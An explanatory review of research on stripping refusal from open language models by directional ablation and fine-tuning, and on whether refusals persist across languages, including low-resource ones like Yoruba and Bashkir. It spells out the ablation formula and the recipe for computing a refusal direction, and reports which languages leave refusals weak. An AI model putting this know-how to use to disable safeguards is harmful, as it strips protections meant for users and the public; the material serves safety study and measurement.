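# Refusals that return in other languages and in multi-turn dialogue after safety removal

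## How is refusal removed from a model, and what would count as its return?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies that offer such models as assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or with building a weapon. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Refusing is one expression of harmlessness, a wider disposition to avoid causing harm. Harmlessness can also appear as a warning, a correction or a safer version of the answer.

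Hobbyists and researchers who remove these refusals mostly work with English requests sent as single messages, and they mostly test the result on the same kind of request. In ordinary use, people write to models in many languages and hold conversations that run to dozens of messages. A model that answers everything in a short English test could still refuse under those conditions. If it does, the pattern of its refusals is evidence about how training stored harmlessness in the model and how much of it the removal affected.

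### Refusal training, and models without it

A model first learns from a very large body of general text, but its refusals come mainly from the training that follows. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes one developer's version of this training. xAI first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example replies that reasoned about the company's refusal policy. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced its own replies and a scoring system rewarded the better ones. This stage included benign as well as harmful requests, because a model that learns only to decline will also decline sensitive but legitimate questions. xAI tested refusals with several thousand single-message requests in six languages, and the model violated the policy in almost none of them. The test did not cover conversations or the several dozen other languages that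 the model supports.

Developers want versions of their models that do not refuse, partly because they cannot tell what a model knows about pathogens if it declines every question about them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) therefore reports tests on "helpful-only" snapshots, which lack the harmlessness training, alongside the ordinary ones. Such models also serve as controls. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined why models trained on wrong answers in one narrow area start behaving badly in others. To test whether safety training affects this, the paper repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse, and the bad behaviour spread to a similar degree. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, have a further reason to study a version that does not refuse. Anyone can alter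 a published model, so the protection that refusal training offers depends on how completely an alteration can undo it.

Most of the research covers two kinds of removal. One is fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on examples in which harmful requests are answered. This gradually adjusts the weights until the model is more likely to answer such requests than to decline them. Researchers do not choose which internal feature changes, and the effect on a language absent from the examples depends on how the model generalizes.

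Directional ablation subtracts the part of a model's internal state that lies along a chosen direction. The direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests.

### The refusal direction and its ablation

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each at its own position in the sequence. At every position it holds a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. The text then passes through a stack of layers, as many as 80 in the larger open models. Each layer reads the vectors and adds something to them:

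state after the layer = state before the layer + what the layer adds

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and another part processes each position separately. What an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless something cancels it. By the last positions of a request, the model has processed the whole request, and the vectors there shape how the reply begins.

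To find a refusal direction, researchers record these vectors for a group of harmful requests and a group of harmless ones, at the same layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Features that the two groups share, such as the grammar of an instruction, largely cancel, and r captures how the groups differ on average. Dividing r by its length gives a vector of length 1 that points the same way. With r in that form, ablation replaces each state x with

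x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. It measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that length along r from x.

Suppose a model's internal states have two dimensions and average (5, 4) on harmful requests and (2, 0) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector r is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 along r. Subtracting 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.72, 4.96), leaves (1.28, −0.96). The harmless average has a component of 1.2 along r, and subtracting (0.72, 0.96) from (2, 0) also leaves (1.28, −0.96). The two averages are now the same, so later layers can no longer use the gap between them.

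Individual requests can still stand out. A harmful request with the state (5, 5) ends up at (0.8, −0.6), away from the averages, and a real state has thousands more entries that may retain traces of the difference. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, argues that refusal lies along several directions. The vector r also depends on the requests used to compute the averages, which were at first in English, although Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that the English direction also has a strong effect in many other languages.

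### The original result in English

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) established the method in 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful English instructions. Ablating a single direction in each model sharply reduced the refusals and produced harmful answers. Adding the direction to the models' states on harmless instructions made them refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two interventions are good evidence that the direction causes refusals and does not merely accompany them.

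Arditi and colleagues also proved that a one-time edit of the weights can have the same effect as ablation while the model runs. Models published with such an edit are called abliterated models. The edit lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, on which all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues attribute this drop to questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the kinds of requests that models refuse.

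"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" presents its result as proof that such a direction exists, but leaves open what the direction represents. It could represent harm or danger as easily as refusal itself. A model that has lost the concept of harm should behave differently in other settings from one that has lost only the tendency to refuse.

### Four explanations for an apparent return

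If an abliterated model answers a harmful request in English but declines the same request in Korean, or on the eighth message of a conversation, the refusal could have four explanations.

When a model refuses requests in another language after safety removal, the removal may never have worked in that language. In that case the refusal persisted rather than returned, and testing in English did not detect it. Measuring the same model's refusal rate in that language before and after the removal would show this. If refusals fall from 95% to 5% in English but only from 95% to 80% in Korean, the removal had little effect in Korean.

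Later layers may also rebuild the refusal after the edit suppresses it in earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) studied a similar effect outside safety research, in language models whose later parts compensate for the loss of an earlier one. In its simplest mathematical model, the output is y = x + f, where x is the main component's contribution and f is a backup's. When x has its normal value, say 5, the backup adds nothing and the output is 5. If a researcher sets x to 0, the backup supplies 5 and the output does not change. Directional ablation erases the direction r throughout the network, so any refusal that later layers rebuild must use a different direction.

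Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of such backups for refusal itself. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to search for sets of features whose suppression turned refusals into answers. For Llama-3.1-8B they found 110 features, 77 of which were inactive on the requests tested. Leaving those 77 out of the suppression should have made no difference, but it reduced the number of requests on which suppression worked from about 600 to 372 out of 861. The researchers concluded that the inactive features switch on once the active ones are suppressed.

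*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers another explanation of self-repair in general. The study varied the strength of a signal in small steps instead of deleting it, and modeled a later component's contribution as E = own + γλ, where λ is 1 for the intact signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for a reversed one. With invented values of own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is gone and 4 when it is reversed. The component was already counteracting the signal in the intact model, and deleting the signal only removes that effect. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 followed a line of this form. The task was judging statements true or false, so applying the result to refusal is conjecture. If it holds there, some refusals that appear rebuilt would come from a component that was always active, rather than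 from a spare mechanism that switches on when the first fails.

Earlier text in a conversation can cause a refusal. A model takes all the preceding text as input for each new reply, so a request in the eighth message comes with context that the same request sent alone lacks. In their English-language study, Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. Without one, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests. With its default system prompt, which asks for safe answers, it did so for 22.6%. The safety wording doesn't seem to explain the drop by itself, because the same wording barely affected an edited Qwen 7B, which went from 79.2% to 75.5%. Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts of any kind. The case is also hard to classify as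 a return of refusal, because one could equally say that the removal never worked when that prompt was present.

A refusal in a long conversation may also be due to chance, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a model declines 5% of harmful requests regardless of what came before, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one refusal in ten requests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Refusals on the eighth message are evidence that the conversation has an effect only if they are more frequent there than on the first. Chance can matter a lot even in an unmodified model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times with identical wording. Every request received at least one reply without a standard refusal phrase, and for half of them an AI judge rated at least one reply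 as a convincing and specific answer.

The fourth possibility is that the model did not refuse and the measurement is wrong. A model with a poor command of a language may produce garbled text, reply in another language or repeat the question. Someone who counts only harmful answers will see fewer of them and may mistake the drop for restored safety.

### What the two common rates measure

Studies report two main figures. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The attack success rate is the share that get a reply a human or automatic judge considers harmful. Several ordinary kinds of reply count toward one rate but not the other.

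| Reply to a harmful request | Compliance, if the judge looks for refusal phrases | Attack success, if the judge looks for a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| A plain refusal | No | No |
| A harmful answer | Yes | Yes |
| A correction of the request's false premise | Yes | No |
| The request itself, translated or repeated | Yes | No |
| An apology followed by a harmful answer | No | Yes |

In real models, an opening refusal or offer to help doesn't always match the rest of the reply. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama-3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it offered to help and then explained why the Earth is round. An edited Qwen 72B opened with a refusal and then gave the forbidden outline anyway. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored refusal and harmful content separately. Terms also vary between papers. Prakash and colleagues count any reply that is not a refusal as a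 successful attack, so their attack success rate is the same as the compliance rate.

The gap between the two rates can be very large in low-resource languages, which have little text and few tools available for training models. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into such languages, put them to three unmodified models, translated the replies into English and scored them by several methods. Matching against a list of refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while an AI judge that rated how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. In a set of 50 replies from one model, 31 simply translated the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped anyone do harm. The phrase-matching score was further inflated because a request counted as a success if the reply to any one of its four translated versions contained no listed phrase.

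Better judges do not fully remove the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a reply can contain toxic language without fulfilling the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) documents two failures in its own tests on encoded requests. A judge meant to detect successful attacks was in practice detecting the absence of a refusal, to within 0.01, and a second judge counted replies that only echoed the encoded text as refusals. The paper withdrew every attack success rate it had measured. The second error matters more here because it counts a model's confusion as refusal.

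AI judges appear to measure refusal more reliably than unsafe content. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges with human annotators on 185 replies to requests that mixed English, Chinese and Spanish. The judges matched the human verdict on refusal in 182 and 183 cases, and on unsafe content in 178 and 177. In an earlier pilot, changing the judge raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash replies labelled unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%, although the replies were identical. Differences between request types changed far less. Comparing two languages under one judge is therefore more reliable than comparing percentages from two studies with different judges. This evidence comes from languages that AI judges handle well.

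AI judges are weaker in low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found that only 33 of the 650 language-processing papers that mention AI judges used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. It reports inconsistent verdicts, scores that are often too high for low-resource languages, and frequent reliance on a single judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating the judge separately for each language.

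Many studies translate the replies before judging them, so that the judge doesn't have to read an unfamiliar language. Wang and colleagues machine-translated 572 English requests into each language, translated the replies back into English, and passed them to WildGuard, a model that classifies replies as refusals or answers. Either translation can distort the result. A request may lose its harmful meaning, in which case answering it is not a safety failure, and a hesitant or broken reply may become fluent English. Zhou and colleagues had an AI model check 3,355 prompts they had assembled using machine translation, and excluded 270 that had lost their original intent.

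For small languages, there may be nobody to check translated prompts properly. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, reviewed machine translations into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and acknowledges that confidence is lowest for Bashkir. The English originals can also be flawed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) re-examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier benchmark and found that only one clearly broke the policy in question. An unmodified model has little reason to refuse the other nine, so a modified model's answers to them are little evidence that refusal was removed.

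### Comparing removals across languages

Even with perfect judges, raw compliance rates would mislead, because models do not refuse equally well in all languages to begin with. Wang and colleagues found that an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. In Yoruba a removal has little left to remove. Ivanova corrects for this with a normalized effect, which divides the rise in compliance by the largest rise that was possible:

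normalized effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The normalized effect is the increase in compliance divided by the refusal rate before the removal. A value of 1 means that no refusals are left, 0 means that nothing changed, and a negative value means that the model refuses more often than before. In an invented example, compliance rises from 10% to 91% in one language, an effect of 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90, and from 88% to 98% in another, an effect of 0.10 / 0.12 = 0.83. The removal eliminated most of the refusals in both languages, although the raw increases of 81 and 10 points suggest that it hardly worked in the second.

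The correction makes the estimate more sensitive to small disturbances when a model already complies with most requests. On a test of 572 requests, a model that starts at 10% compliance refuses about 515 of them, and one that starts at 88% refuses only about 69. For the second model, a drop in compliance from 88% to 84%, which a change in translation quality might cause, yields an effect of −0.33. The formula also has every weakness of the compliance rate, including the counting of garbled replies as answers.

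## Does removing the English refusal direction remove refusal in other languages?

Deleting the English refusal direction also removes most refusals in other languages where the model refuses reliably. The main evidence is a NeurIPS 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who computed a refusal direction from English requests, ablated it, and sent the altered models harmful requests in 14 languages.

The English-centred hypothesis is that a direction found in English also controls refusal in other languages, perhaps because models that learned mostly from English text pass other languages through English-like internal states. The stronger universal hypothesis is that a direction from any language the model handles well will work about as well as the English one, so removing a direction computed from Thai requests would also stop refusals in English. Both would be wrong if a model had learned to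 refuse separately in each language, because deleting the English direction would then leave its Korean or Arabic refusals almost untouched.

### The PolyRefuse test

Wang and colleagues built the study's dataset, PolyRefuse, by using Google Translate to put the English requests that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 other languages, which use seven writing systems between them. In each language, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a direction and kept 572 harmful requests for testing. The test requests are the same in every language, so a difference in results between two languages can't come from milder requests in one of them, unless the translation made them milder.

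To check for that, the researchers translated the test requests back into English and scored how close the meaning was to the original, with 100 as a perfect match. Dutch scored 91.4, Korean 84.1, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba, a West African language with about 47 million speakers, 72.4. A low score may reflect errors in the original translation or in the translation back into English. The translated requests also keep the concerns and phrasing of the English originals, so PolyRefuse can't show whether a Korean speaker who asks for something harmful in their own words might get a different response. It also doesn't test conversations, since every request is a single message.

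Before computing a direction, the researchers dropped the harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer. They identified these from the probabilities the model gave to the first token of its reply:

refusal score = ln(probability of a refusal opening) − ln(probability of any other opening)

Typical refusal openings were "I" in English, "Ich" in German and the start of an apology in Korean. If such openings have a combined probability of 0.8, the score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the probability is 0.3, the score is about −0.8 and the request is excluded. The harmful average therefore includes only harmful requests that the model tends to refuse.

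The models differed a good deal before any ablation. These are the shares of harmful requests that three unmodified models answered, in percent:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
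| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Gemma refuses well in every language except Yoruba. Llama refuses well in the European languages but much less well in Japanese and Korean. Wang and colleagues call languages with stable and robust refusals "safety-aligned", but the label covers a wide range of refusal rates. It includes Thai, even though Qwen answered about a fifth of the harmful Thai requests. All three models date from 2024, and the results may not carry over to newer models whose safety training covers more languages.

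### Compliance after the ablation

Ablating the English refusal direction substantially raised compliance in every safety-aligned language for all the models tested, which came from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. Models that had refused well across many languages, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, lost their refusals too. When Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, compliance in English rose from 4.9% to 99.8%.

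Gemma refused less often in Yoruba to begin with, and removing the English direction raised its compliance there from 57% to 87%, a normalized effect of 0.30 / 0.43, or about 0.70. Most of its Yoruba refusals disappeared, but Gemma still refused about 13% of the requests, or about 74 of 572. Ivanova points out that Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little training text, and Ivanova's own tests in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik gave more mixed results.

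To test the universal hypothesis, Wang and colleagues computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests and ablated each one in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Whichever direction they ablated, compliance in the safety-aligned languages rose to nearly 90% or higher. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from about 58% to over 90%, slightly higher than with the English direction. At least some of the Yoruba refusals that survived the English ablation therefore seem to depend on a direction close to the English one rather than on a mechanism specific to Yoruba.

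Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well, but Ivanova describes the transfer of the Yoruba direction as limited. The filter on training requests may be one reason. If the model answers most harmful requests in Yoruba, there are few refused ones to average, and those few may be unusual. A poor estimate of the direction would then explain the weak transfer, even if Yoruba refusals use the same mechanism as English ones.

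These results are strong evidence against a separate refusal mechanism for each language, but weaker evidence on whether English has a special role. If a model converts German requests into English-like internal states, a direction computed from German requests would be close to the English direction and would therefore work in every language. The test would then support the universal hypothesis even though the processing still centred on English.

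Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, computed one refusal direction from ten high-resource languages, including English, and compared it with the direction from English alone. Removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing the English direction in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and about equally in Llama-3.1-8B. The improvement fits better with the idea that each language's direction, including the English one, is an imperfect estimate of a common direction. If the other languages' directions were instead approximations of the English one, adding those nine languages should have made the direction less accurate.

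### What remained of refusal and harmlessness

A compliance rate of 90% is a large change for a model that had refused nearly everything, but after ablation the model still refused 57 of 572 test requests. Wang and colleagues applied the ablation while the model ran, under controlled conditions. Tests of published abliterated models have given weaker results in some languages.

The study's appendix also prints Gemma-2-9B's replies to a request for a social media campaign ridiculing overweight people, before and after ablating the English direction. It shows replies in 11 of the study's languages, all but Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. The intact model declined in all 11, often offering to help with something kinder. After the ablation, it produced campaign ideas in all 11, and the Spanish and Russian plans mocked overweight people as requested.

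In Korean, Gemma instead proposed short videos in which people of all ages talk about their bodies, and it encouraged viewers to think well of their own. Wang and colleagues call this a "shallow jailbreak" and report that such replies make up a relatively small fraction of the compliant ones. The Japanese reply was similar, inviting people to post photos of the parts of their body they like under the title "Love Your Shape". In German, Gemma warned that the campaign could go wrong, then gave ideas for it.

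All of these replies count as compliance, but in Korean and Japanese the model avoided the harm by changing the task. On this request at least, the ablation removed the refusal but left some of the model's wider harmlessness in place. One request to one model isn't enough to tell whether this happens more often in Korean and Japanese than in Spanish. Separate attack success rates for each language would help answer that.

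### Why one deletion works in many languages

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that the refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel. They computed the cosine similarity between the refusal direction of one language and the corresponding harmful-minus-harmless difference in another, across all layers of each model. The similarity was consistently high and peaked around the layers from which they had taken the directions.

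An invented example shows why rough agreement is enough. Suppose later layers produce a refusal whenever an internal state extends more than 5 units along the English direction. Harmful English requests average 10 units and harmless ones 2. Ablating the English direction sets every request to 0, and the model refuses nothing. Now ablate a German direction instead, one that has cosine similarity c with the English direction. If the rest of the state is unrelated to both directions, the harmful English average becomes

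10 × (1 − c²)

With c = 0.9 this is 1.9, far below 5, so the refusals disappear although the two directions differ. With c = 0.5 it is 7.5, and most refusals would survive. Directions from different languages can therefore have the same effect on refusals without being identical.

Refusal directions in low-resource languages may be less parallel to the English one. Ivanova found that the Yoruba direction in Qwen2.5-14B diverged substantially from the English direction, but Wang and colleagues describe approximately parallel directions in their three smaller models, including for Yoruba.

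### Why intact models still refuse less outside English

Even if the same direction controls refusal in every language, an unmodified model can refuse less reliably in some languages than in others. Unmodified Llama-3.1-8B answers 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 29.2% in Korean. According to Wang and colleagues, such gaps arise because the internal states for harmful and harmless requests lie closer together outside English, which weakens the refusal signal.

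They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be the average distance to the states in its own group and b the average distance to the states in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A request at distance 4 from its own group and 8 from the other scores 0.5. If the distance to its own group is 6 instead, the score drops to 0.25. Averaged over all requests, the scores were as follows:

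| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 |
| Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 |
| Korean | 0.253 | 0.223 | 0.287 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 |

English has the highest score in each model, as the explanation requires, but the other languages fit it badly. In Llama, Yoruba has the cleanest separation after English, yet the model answers 82.9% of harmful Yoruba requests. German has the lowest score of the six languages and a compliance rate of only 3.5%. Korean also scores above German, yet Llama complies far more often in Korean. Qwen's Yoruba score is also too high to fit the explanation. Gemma is the only one of the three models in which Yoruba is the least separated language. Ivanova's figures for Qwen2.5-14B are closer to what the explanation predicts,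 with 0.356 for English and 0.085 for Yoruba, so the result seems to depend on the model.

The silhouette score may be the wrong measure, because it uses distance in every dimension, whereas refusal depends on how far a state extends along one direction. In the invented example, suppose harmful Yoruba requests average 4 units along the English direction and harmless ones average −2. The two groups are 6 units apart, but a typical harmful request is below the threshold of 5, so the model answers it. The model refuses the harmful requests that exceed 5, but ablation sets every request to 0 along this direction, which is below the threshold. An intact model can therefore refuse less in Yoruba than in English even though removing the English direction stops refusals in both languages.

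Some of Wang and colleagues' observations support this version. In their plots, the harmful requests that a model answered lie between the harmless requests and the harmful ones it refused. They computed the average difference between the internal states for answered and refused harmful requests, then shifted internal states along it. Shifting answered requests towards the refused group made the models refuse nearly all of them in most cases. Llama then refused every such request in German, Russian and Thai, but still answered 21.3% of those in Korean. The opposite shift made Llama answer between 21% and 100% of the requests it had refused, depending on the language. For Qwen and Gemma, the range was about 20% to 38%.

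Another test added the refusal direction to the states of unmodified models:

x' = x + αr

where α sets the strength. If harmful requests in some languages merely fall short of a threshold, a push along r should carry them over it. With directions from English, German or Thai, compliance dropped close to zero in most languages. In Yoruba it fell from about 58% to 28%, so the push restored many refusals but not all. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring* offers a parallel on a larger scale: *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that steering with internal states from English restored refusal in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.35 points. A constant push has a cost, though, since it moves harmless requests towards the threshold as well.

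Aziz and colleagues measured how far requests extend along the refusal direction. They expanded PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same Llama and Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request still had a better than 85% chance of extending further along the pooled direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful requests in low-resource languages extended less far on average, and restoring refusal took a stronger push along the direction. The models still answered some requests after that push, so the difference in position does not explain every failure to refuse.

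Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, agree that the refusal mechanism in low-resource languages is often "intact but untriggered", but they found a much weaker harmfulness signal in the models' weakest languages. They tested 18 languages on a set of models that included the same Llama and Qwen models. In Yoruba and Zulu, classifiers using the models' late-layer internal states were close to chance at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The choice of harmless requests may explain part of the disagreement. PolyRefuse takes them from a collection of everyday instructions, which differ from harmful requests in topic and wording as well as in harm. *Minionese* rewrites each harmful request into a harmless one with the same structure and similar length. If a model picks up only the general topic of a Yoruba request, a classifier could still separate the two groups in PolyRefuse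 but fail on the matched requests in *Minionese*.

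## Do refusals survive in low-resource languages?

Removing the English refusal direction also removes most refusals in the low-resource languages tested so far. In some of these languages, though, the unmodified model rarely refused. Most of the evidence comes from Ivanova, who repeated Wang and colleagues' ablation experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

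Belarusian is close to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers, and Tajik is related to Farsi and written in Cyrillic. On a common scale of language resources, where class 5 has the most, Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba in class 2. Belarusian is in class 3 with Thai, so it is a milder test than the other two.

### Compliance before and after the ablation

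After Ivanova ablated the English direction, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 4.9% to 99.8% in English, from 24.7% to 99.8% in Belarusian, from 87.9% to 97.7% in Bashkir and from 92.0% to 99.1% in Tajik. Out of 572 requests in each language, the model still refused about 1 in English, 1 in Belarusian, 13 in Bashkir and 5 in Tajik.

The raw rise in Bashkir is only about 10 percentage points, but the normalized effect is large:

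(0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.098 / 0.121 ≈ 0.81

For Tajik, the effect is 0.071 / 0.080, or about 0.89. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few refusals to remove. Ivanova's 95% confidence interval for Bashkir compliance after the ablation is 96.5% to 98.8%, which corresponds to an effect between 0.71 and 0.90.

Refusal did not return in any of the three languages. The ablated model declined almost none of the requests that it had declined before. In Bashkir and Tajik, however, refusal was already weak before ablation. In Tajik, the ablation accounts for about 7 of the 99 percentage points of compliance. Someone who tested only the ablated model could miss this, because it complies with nearly all requests in all four languages.

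Ivanova also reports that the share of harmful replies in Belarusian rose from 16% to 91% after the ablation. Roughly one reply in eleven was then neither a refusal nor harmful.

### Directions from Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova also computed a refusal direction from each of the other three languages and ablated it in all four. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model then answered, with the normalized effect in brackets.

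| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 97.7 (0.81) | 99.1 (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.93) | 95.5 (0.94) | 89.5 (0.13) | 96.5 (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.01) | 43.9 (0.25) | 72.2 (−1.30) | 84.6 (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.30) | 71.9 (0.63) | 88.6 (0.06) | 92.0 (0.00) |

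The Belarusian direction works nearly as well as the English one on English and Belarusian requests. The Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English refusals, and the Tajik direction has no effect on Tajik ones. The compliance rates of 72% to 92% in the lower right of the table are no higher than before the ablation, apart from a negligible rise in one case, so they don't show successful removal.

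Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Directions transfer well from languages in which the model refuses reliably (English) or fairly often (Belarusian), but fail when they come from languages in which it rarely refuses. The table supports this for Bashkir, but less well for Tajik, whose direction removed 63% of the Belarusian refusals and 30% of the English ones. Tajik's direction also worked better than Bashkir's on English requests, even though Tajik had fewer refusals before the ablation, so a direction's quality doesn't simply follow the refusal rate. It more closely follows the silhouette scores, which were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. The directions' effectiveness on English requests followed the same order, but four languages are too few to establish the pattern.

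### Why a Bashkir direction might fail in Bashkir

The strangest result came from ablating Bashkir's own direction, which made the model answer fewer Bashkir requests. Compliance fell from 87.9% to 72.2%, as refusals rose from about 69 to 159. The confidence interval for the lower figure, 68.4% to 76.1%, is well below the starting rate, so the choice of test requests doesn't explain the fall.

As with Yoruba, the direction may be a poor estimate, because the filter that Ivanova took from Wang and colleagues leaves few harmful requests to average. Aziz and colleagues' version of the dataset has 260 harmful training requests per language. If the filter kept the same share of requests as Ivanova's model refuses, about 31 would remain in Bashkir and 21 in Tajik, compared with the 128 that Wang and colleagues used. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples,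 so averaging 31 requests instead of 128 roughly doubles it.

A small gap between the two groups makes the same error matter more. Let g be the length of the true difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and e the length of an error at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the estimated and the true direction is then

c = g / √(g² + e²)

With invented values of g = 10 and e = 3, c is about 0.96, and ablating the estimate leaves 1 − c², or about 8%, of the true component. With g = 3 and e = 6, also invented, c is about 0.45 and 80% of the component remains. The second case resembles Bashkir, which has few refused requests and poorly separated groups.

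Noise of this kind can explain why the Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik, but it can't by itself explain why compliance in Bashkir fell. Removing a badly chosen direction may also remove information that the model needs for other purposes. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues ablated two directions that their selection method had rejected. One ablation left refusals unchanged, and the other removed about half of them. Both lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than two points, and one cut its score on a science test from 52.4 to 32.8. Ablating the direction that the method had selected removed nearly all refusals and barely changed either score.

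If the Bashkir ablation damaged the model's Bashkir in this way, some of the additional refusals may be broken replies or statements that the model did not understand. This explanation fits the fact that the ablation lowered compliance only in Bashkir and Tajik, the two languages in which the model's internal states separate worst. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, show how common such replies are even without ablation. They tested four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-14B, and used an AI judge to sort the models' non-harmful answers. When the models had to answer in Igbo, only 8.9% of these answers were genuine refusals. In another 19.3%, the model declined because of the language, and 69.6% were unusable.

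Automatic scoring could easily miss damage to a model's Bashkir. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), three native speakers rated the correctness of Bashkir text from several models on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B 3.82 and the much older GPT-2 2.33. AI judges reversed the order, giving them 2.56 and 2.66. Damaged output seems the most likely explanation for the fall in compliance, but Bashkir speakers would need to read the replies from before and after the ablation to confirm it.

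### Signals at different depths

Ivanova offers another explanation for the weak transfer. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, and the English direction comes from layer 30. At that layer, the Bashkir and English directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. When Ivanova compared the directions across all layers, the similarity peaked at around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. The model may represent something related to refusal in both languages, but at a different stage of processing than in English.

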